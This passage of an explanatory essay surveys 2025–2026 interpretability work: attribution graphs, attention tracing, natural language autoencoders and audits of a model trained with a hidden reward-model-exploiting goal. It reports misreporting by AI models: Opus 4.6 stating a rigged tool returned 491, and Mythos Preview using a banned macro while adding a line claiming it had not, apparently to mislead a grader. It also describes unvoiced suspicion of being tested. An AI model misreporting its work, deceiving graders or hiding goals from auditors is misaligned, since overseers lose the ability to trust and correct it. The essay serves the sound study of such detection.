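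However, the team had the idea only after noticing that an RM-bias feature was often active on this marker, so the test was not blind. An auditor would also have to pick out the two important features from the other 81. That was fairly easy here because the training data contained passages describing the goal, which made the two features simple to label. A reader of the blog post on the Alignment Forum remarked on how much of the work depended on the training data, and Marks agreed that the explicit documents were plausibly important for every technique the team had tried. A goal that emerged gradually from rewards might have no such documents, and its features could be much harder to recognise.

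The SAE's training data also matters. The SAEs available during the game had been trained partly on conversations. The team later found that SAEs trained only on the pretraining data, including the fictional documents, had clearer features for the RM biases. They suspect that even a small number of conversations can cause separate traits of the Assistant to merge into a few general "Assistant" features. If so, an auditor who trains an SAE on conversations could lose the features the audit is meant to find.

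## July 2025 to 2026: from research examples to the audit of a released model

The March 2025 case studies show that attribution graphs can sometimes reveal a mechanism that isn't apparent from the model's text. An auditor also needs to know how to interpret graphs that reveal nothing. Lindsey and colleagues considered this for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They wrote that using their method and finding no problems would be only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, because the method could easily have missed the problem.

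An invented example shows how modest. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim, and uses a method that would detect such an aim a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance becomes

(0.10 × 0.75) ÷ (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.077

The audit has lowered the auditor's estimate from 10% to about 8%.

An investigator is more likely to miss something when the reasoning is long, because they can study graphs for only a tiny share of the tokens. Ameisen told Latent Space that most of the interesting things language models do are spread over many tokens, and suggested comparing one whole series of outputs with another. Ameisen also said that the field did not yet have good ways to explain the model's attention mechanism.

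### Explaining what a model attends to

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues published *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, which presents a method meant to explain why a model attends to one part of a prompt and not another. Each attention head scores the tokens it can draw on and takes most of its information from those with the highest scores. The team's original graphs left these scores unexplained, and the new method breaks them down.

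A score depends on the model's activity at two positions: the one that is gathering information, *x*, and the one it might gather from, *y*. In a standard attention layer,

score = *x*ᵀ *W* *y*

where *W* is a matrix of weights that the head has learned. Sparse autoencoders can break both *x* and *y* into features. Multiplying out the formula then gives one term for each pair of features, with feature *i* at the first position and feature *j* at the second:

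*a*ᵢ × *a*ⱼ × (*v*ᵢᵀ *W* *v*ⱼ)

Here *a* is a feature's activation and *v* is its direction. The score is the sum of these terms, plus terms for constant biases and for whatever the autoencoders failed to reconstruct. Researchers can therefore rank the pairs by size to see which ones contributed most to the head's attention.

They also need to know which heads carried the information along each edge of the graph. In the original graphs, an edge could skip many layers, and the number of possible routes through the attention heads grew exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using autoencoder features at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. But this makes the effects passing through the MLPs nonlinear, so the graph may be harder to interpret or may apply only to the prompt being studied.

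One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The original graph showed only that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" because it attended to the letter B. The new method showed that features for a correct answer were active on option B, 1945, and that these features caused the attention heads that fetch the answer to attend to that option. When the researchers weakened the features on that option and added them to a wrong one, the model's answer changed.

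Kamath and colleagues applied their method to repeated names, opposites, multiple-choice questions and simple checks of whether a statement is correct, but not to the cosine prompt. Their paper therefore does not test the conjecture that features related to sycophancy draw the model toward the hint.

The method might not settle the question on its own, either. A head divides a fixed amount of attention among tokens, so a full explanation would also have to cover why the head didn't attend more to the rest of the prompt. Kamath and colleagues could find effects that suppress attention, but only by looking for them by hand.

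### The tool that returned 492

In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model than Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and safety tests, includes a case in which Anthropic used an attribution graph during the alignment assessment.

The case began with an automated audit, in which another Claude model put Opus 4.6 through about 2,400 simulated investigations. The audit found that Opus 4.6 sometimes claimed a tool had returned the expected result when it had returned a wrong or surprising one. In the example Anthropic studied, a user asked the model to use a code tool to solve a maths problem whose answer was 491. The testers had rigged the tool to return 492, but Opus 4.6 reported that the tool had returned 491.

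Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, including Ameisen, later gave more details in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The system prompt described the tool's output as hidden from the user for security reasons, but told the model to report results accurately. The model did not mention any conflict between its answer and the tool's.

The user received the right number with a false account of where it came from. That does little harm in arithmetic, but someone who asks a model to run a test or take a measurement usually most needs to hear about the surprising results.

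Anthropic first looked at which autoencoder features were active. Some represented software bugs and deception, so the researchers investigated whether the model was misreporting the result on purpose. They then built an attribution graph, using the methods of the July 2025 attention paper, and found two mechanisms competing to determine the number. In one, the model attended to the tool's output, where a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active. In the other, it attended back to the user's question, where a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active. The model had worked out an answer while reading the question, before it called the tool, and it reported that answer instead of the tool's.

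Ameisen had described this kind of competition on the podcast, and here the graph shows both sides of it. The outcome is the opposite of the cosine case. Opus 4.6 had a reliable answer of its own, which prevailed over the number supplied from outside.

However, features for deception and mistakes were active on the tokens after the model gave its answer. Anthropic examined this with an activation oracle, a copy of the model fine-tuned to describe pieces of the model's internal activity in words. For the token after "491", one of its descriptions was "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When the researchers had the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

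Anthropic concluded that the model gave the wrong report because it attended to the earlier calculation, and that it then recognised the discrepancy and interpreted its own behaviour as misleading, even deceptive. The company had no evidence that the behaviour led to other kinds of deception, but called the possibility a theoretical concern. Other researchers have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly more broadly.

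### How far the graph rules out intent

The graph is useful for explaining where the number 491 came from, but it doesn't show whether the model misreported the tool's output deliberately. Someone who did so deliberately would probably get 491 from their own calculation too. The report is false because the model attributed the number to the tool, and the graph doesn't explain why it did that.

The timing is the better evidence against a plan to deceive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found references to deception in the descriptions of the model's activity at the misreported answer, but not at the tokens before it. They took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive. If it had planned the false report, some sign of the plan might have appeared earlier. But this argument relies on the tools finding nothing at the earlier tokens, so Lindsey and colleagues'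 caution about missed problems applies here too.

An active feature for deception also doesn't establish that the model intends to deceive. In another case in the system card, Opus 4.6 refused to help a user make safety tests harder for a model to recognise. Features for harmful and deceptive behaviour were active on the user's request, before the model began its reply, and Anthropic interpreted them as the model's assessment of the request. Similarly, the features in the tool case may show only that the model had detected a false statement.

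A model could plausibly notice the mistake only after making it. Kamath and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku checks statements such as "18+5=23" and found no clear sign that it first worked out the sum and then compared the two numbers. Instead, some attention heads responded to a match between the parts of the statement, and others to a mismatch. If Opus 4.6 also uses separate mechanisms to produce an answer and to check one, it could write 491 with the first and detect the conflict with the second, but neither account of the case tests this.

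The model's failure to correct its report is harder to excuse, because it had apparently recognized that the report was false. A graph for the number can't explain this later omission, which is the part of the case that most resembles deception in the ordinary sense. It is also the part the published analysis covers least.

The evidence for the graph itself is also weaker than in the March 2025 studies, because Anthropic reports no inhibition test, such as inhibiting the "ends in 91" feature to see whether the model then reported 492. The conclusion that an earlier calculation displaced the tool's output is reasonable, but it rests on one graph of one transcript.

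The case shows how a company can work around the limit of one graph per token. The researchers found the behaviour through automated conversations, used autoencoder features to identify a possible explanation, and then built a graph for the number that mattered. Anthropic used the graph to diagnose a known problem, and did not offer it as evidence that the model had no others. It judged Opus 4.6 to be well aligned overall mainly on the basis of other work, including behavioural tests, trial use inside and outside the company, and a review of the training data.

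### Describing a model's activity in words

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their paper on a tool called a natural language autoencoder (NLA). This seems to be the tool that the system card called an activation oracle, since both documents report the 491 case with the same kind of free-form description. If so, the paper gives a fuller account of the earlier evidence but doesn't independently confirm it.

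An NLA consists of two models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The first receives the activity at one token and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activity. If *h* is the original activity and *ĥ* is the reconstruction, training the two models together reduces the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Leaving important information out of the description makes the reconstruction worse, which pushes the first model to include it. The NLAs in the paper captured 60–80% of the variation in the activity.

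This training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions. To help keep them readable, the researchers first trained both models on short summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. The descriptions may therefore carry over some of Opus 4.5's assumptions. They also often contain false claims about the text. Claims are more reliable when they concern broad themes rather than details, or when they recur over several tokens.

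The tool nevertheless seems to detect things a model leaves out of its written reasoning. The researchers measured how often Opus 4.6 appeared to suspect that it was being tested by reading the tool's descriptions of 50 random tokens from each response. Signs of suspicion appeared in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced the suspicion. The signs appeared in only 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. As expected, strengthening the model's internal representation of being tested made the signs more common, and weakening it made them less common.

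These measurements do not give the true rate of suspicion. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model openly stated it, apparently because the randomly chosen tokens fell outside the relevant passage.

Anthropic also used NLAs before releasing a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, the instructions prohibited macros (small automated scripts). The model used one anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it, although none of this reasoning appeared in the model's visible output. This is closer to planned deception than the 491 case, but the evidence again depends on NLA descriptions, which sometimes contain fabricated details.

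Long reasoning is still difficult to study with NLAs. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An NLA describes what a model represents at one point, but can't trace how the model computed that representation. Attribution graphs are still useful for that.

### New tests on the model with a hidden goal

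The March 2025 audit left open whether interpretability tools could find a hidden goal if the auditor had no documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues provided some evidence in December 2025, when they recreated the model using Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open-weight model. They trained it on the same fictional documents, then on pairs of better and worse responses instead of reinforcement learning. Like the original, it learned to exploit biases that the researchers had withheld from the second stage of training.

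The copy revealed less about its hidden goal than the original did. Marks and colleagues had sometimes gotten their model to reveal information about reward-model biases by asking it to write the user's next message (1.2% of samples) or to complete a text about an assistant (11.4%). Neither approach worked on the copy once its training was complete, and automated questioning almost never produced a confession.

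Sheshadri and colleagues then examined the model with an existing sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the fictional documents. Among the 20 features most active when the Assistant began its replies, they found one that was active wherever the model exploited a bias, for instance when it recommended a film or gave a country's population. It was also active on the fictional documents. So an autoencoder may help auditors connect the behaviours even if it was not trained on text that describes the goal. But in the original Llama model this feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor might not have understood its significance. The researchers did not run a blind audit to test this.

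Anthropic has since used AI agents for part of the auditing. In July 2025 a team led by Trenton Bricken had agents investigate the original hidden-goal model. According to a summary by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the fictional documents but failed with one that wasn't. The semantic-search comparison had already raised the suspicion that the autoencoder was mainly helping people find incriminating documents, and this result strengthened it.

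Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the original audit. They trained both an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on general text without the fictional documents. To succeed, an agent had to discover that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited documented errors in reward models. The value of each tool depended on which training data the agent could search:

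| Training data the agent could search | Did the NLA help? | Did the autoencoder help? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No |
| Pretraining documents only | No | No |
| All training data | Yes | No |

The first row matters most because earlier tools had not reliably found the goal without the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and read that the behaviour was a known reward-model bias. The autoencoder had features for individual biases but none for the general idea connecting them. This makes Sheshadri and colleagues' finding look less promising for audits, although the two studies used different models and autoencoders.

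In the other rows, the results depended heavily on where the agents looked. Agents with all the training data expected the problem to come from later training and mostly searched there, so they did worse than agents with only the pretraining documents. The agents with only the pretraining documents often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost at once.

This was still an easier test than a real audit. The researchers trained the NLA on the layer where earlier work had found a reward-model feature. When they tried a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor facing an unknown goal would not know which layer to choose. The NLA also started as a copy of the hidden-goal model, so it had indirectly learned from the fictional documents. An auditor could copy a real model in the same way, but the result doesn't show that an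 NLA would recognise a goal that no document had described. The NLA helped agents explain the behaviours but did not significantly increase the number they found.

### Simple tools or open-ended exploration

Results like these are relevant to a wider disagreement about how to do interpretability research. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should judge their methods by measurable progress on practical tasks, and try simple tools before complicated ones. On this view, an elaborate account of a model's internal workings is worth the effort only if researchers can use it to do something they couldn't do with a prompt or a probe.

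Lindsey and colleagues agree that simple tools can test a hypothesis once someone has thought of it. But they argue that thinking of it is often the hardest step and will get harder as models become more capable. Each wrong guess wastes effort, whereas a graph can reveal a mechanism nobody was looking for. They say that when the method works, a trained researcher can spot the main mechanisms in under ten minutes. They believe their case studies revealed things they would not have guessed, but they call this a subjective judgement because they did not record their predictions beforehand or run a blind comparison.

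The clearest support for their argument in the 2026 work comes from NLAs, not graphs. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the NLA described the user as a Russian speaker before any plausible clue had appeared in the message. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect a fault in the training data, and they found examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. It is hard to see what an investigator using a probe would have tested for to find this.

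The 491 case is less clear, because the two accounts give the graph different roles. According to the system card, the researchers suspected deception and found another explanation in the graph. According to the May 2026 paper, they got that explanation from the NLA's descriptions and used the graph to confirm it. The paper recommends using a convenient tool to produce hypotheses and then a more demanding one to check them, which is closer to Nanda's approach.

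If the model misreports the tool's output because it has already worked out the answer, it should do so much less often on problems it can't solve in its head. This simpler check would require only harder problems and the same rigged tool, but neither account reports such a test.
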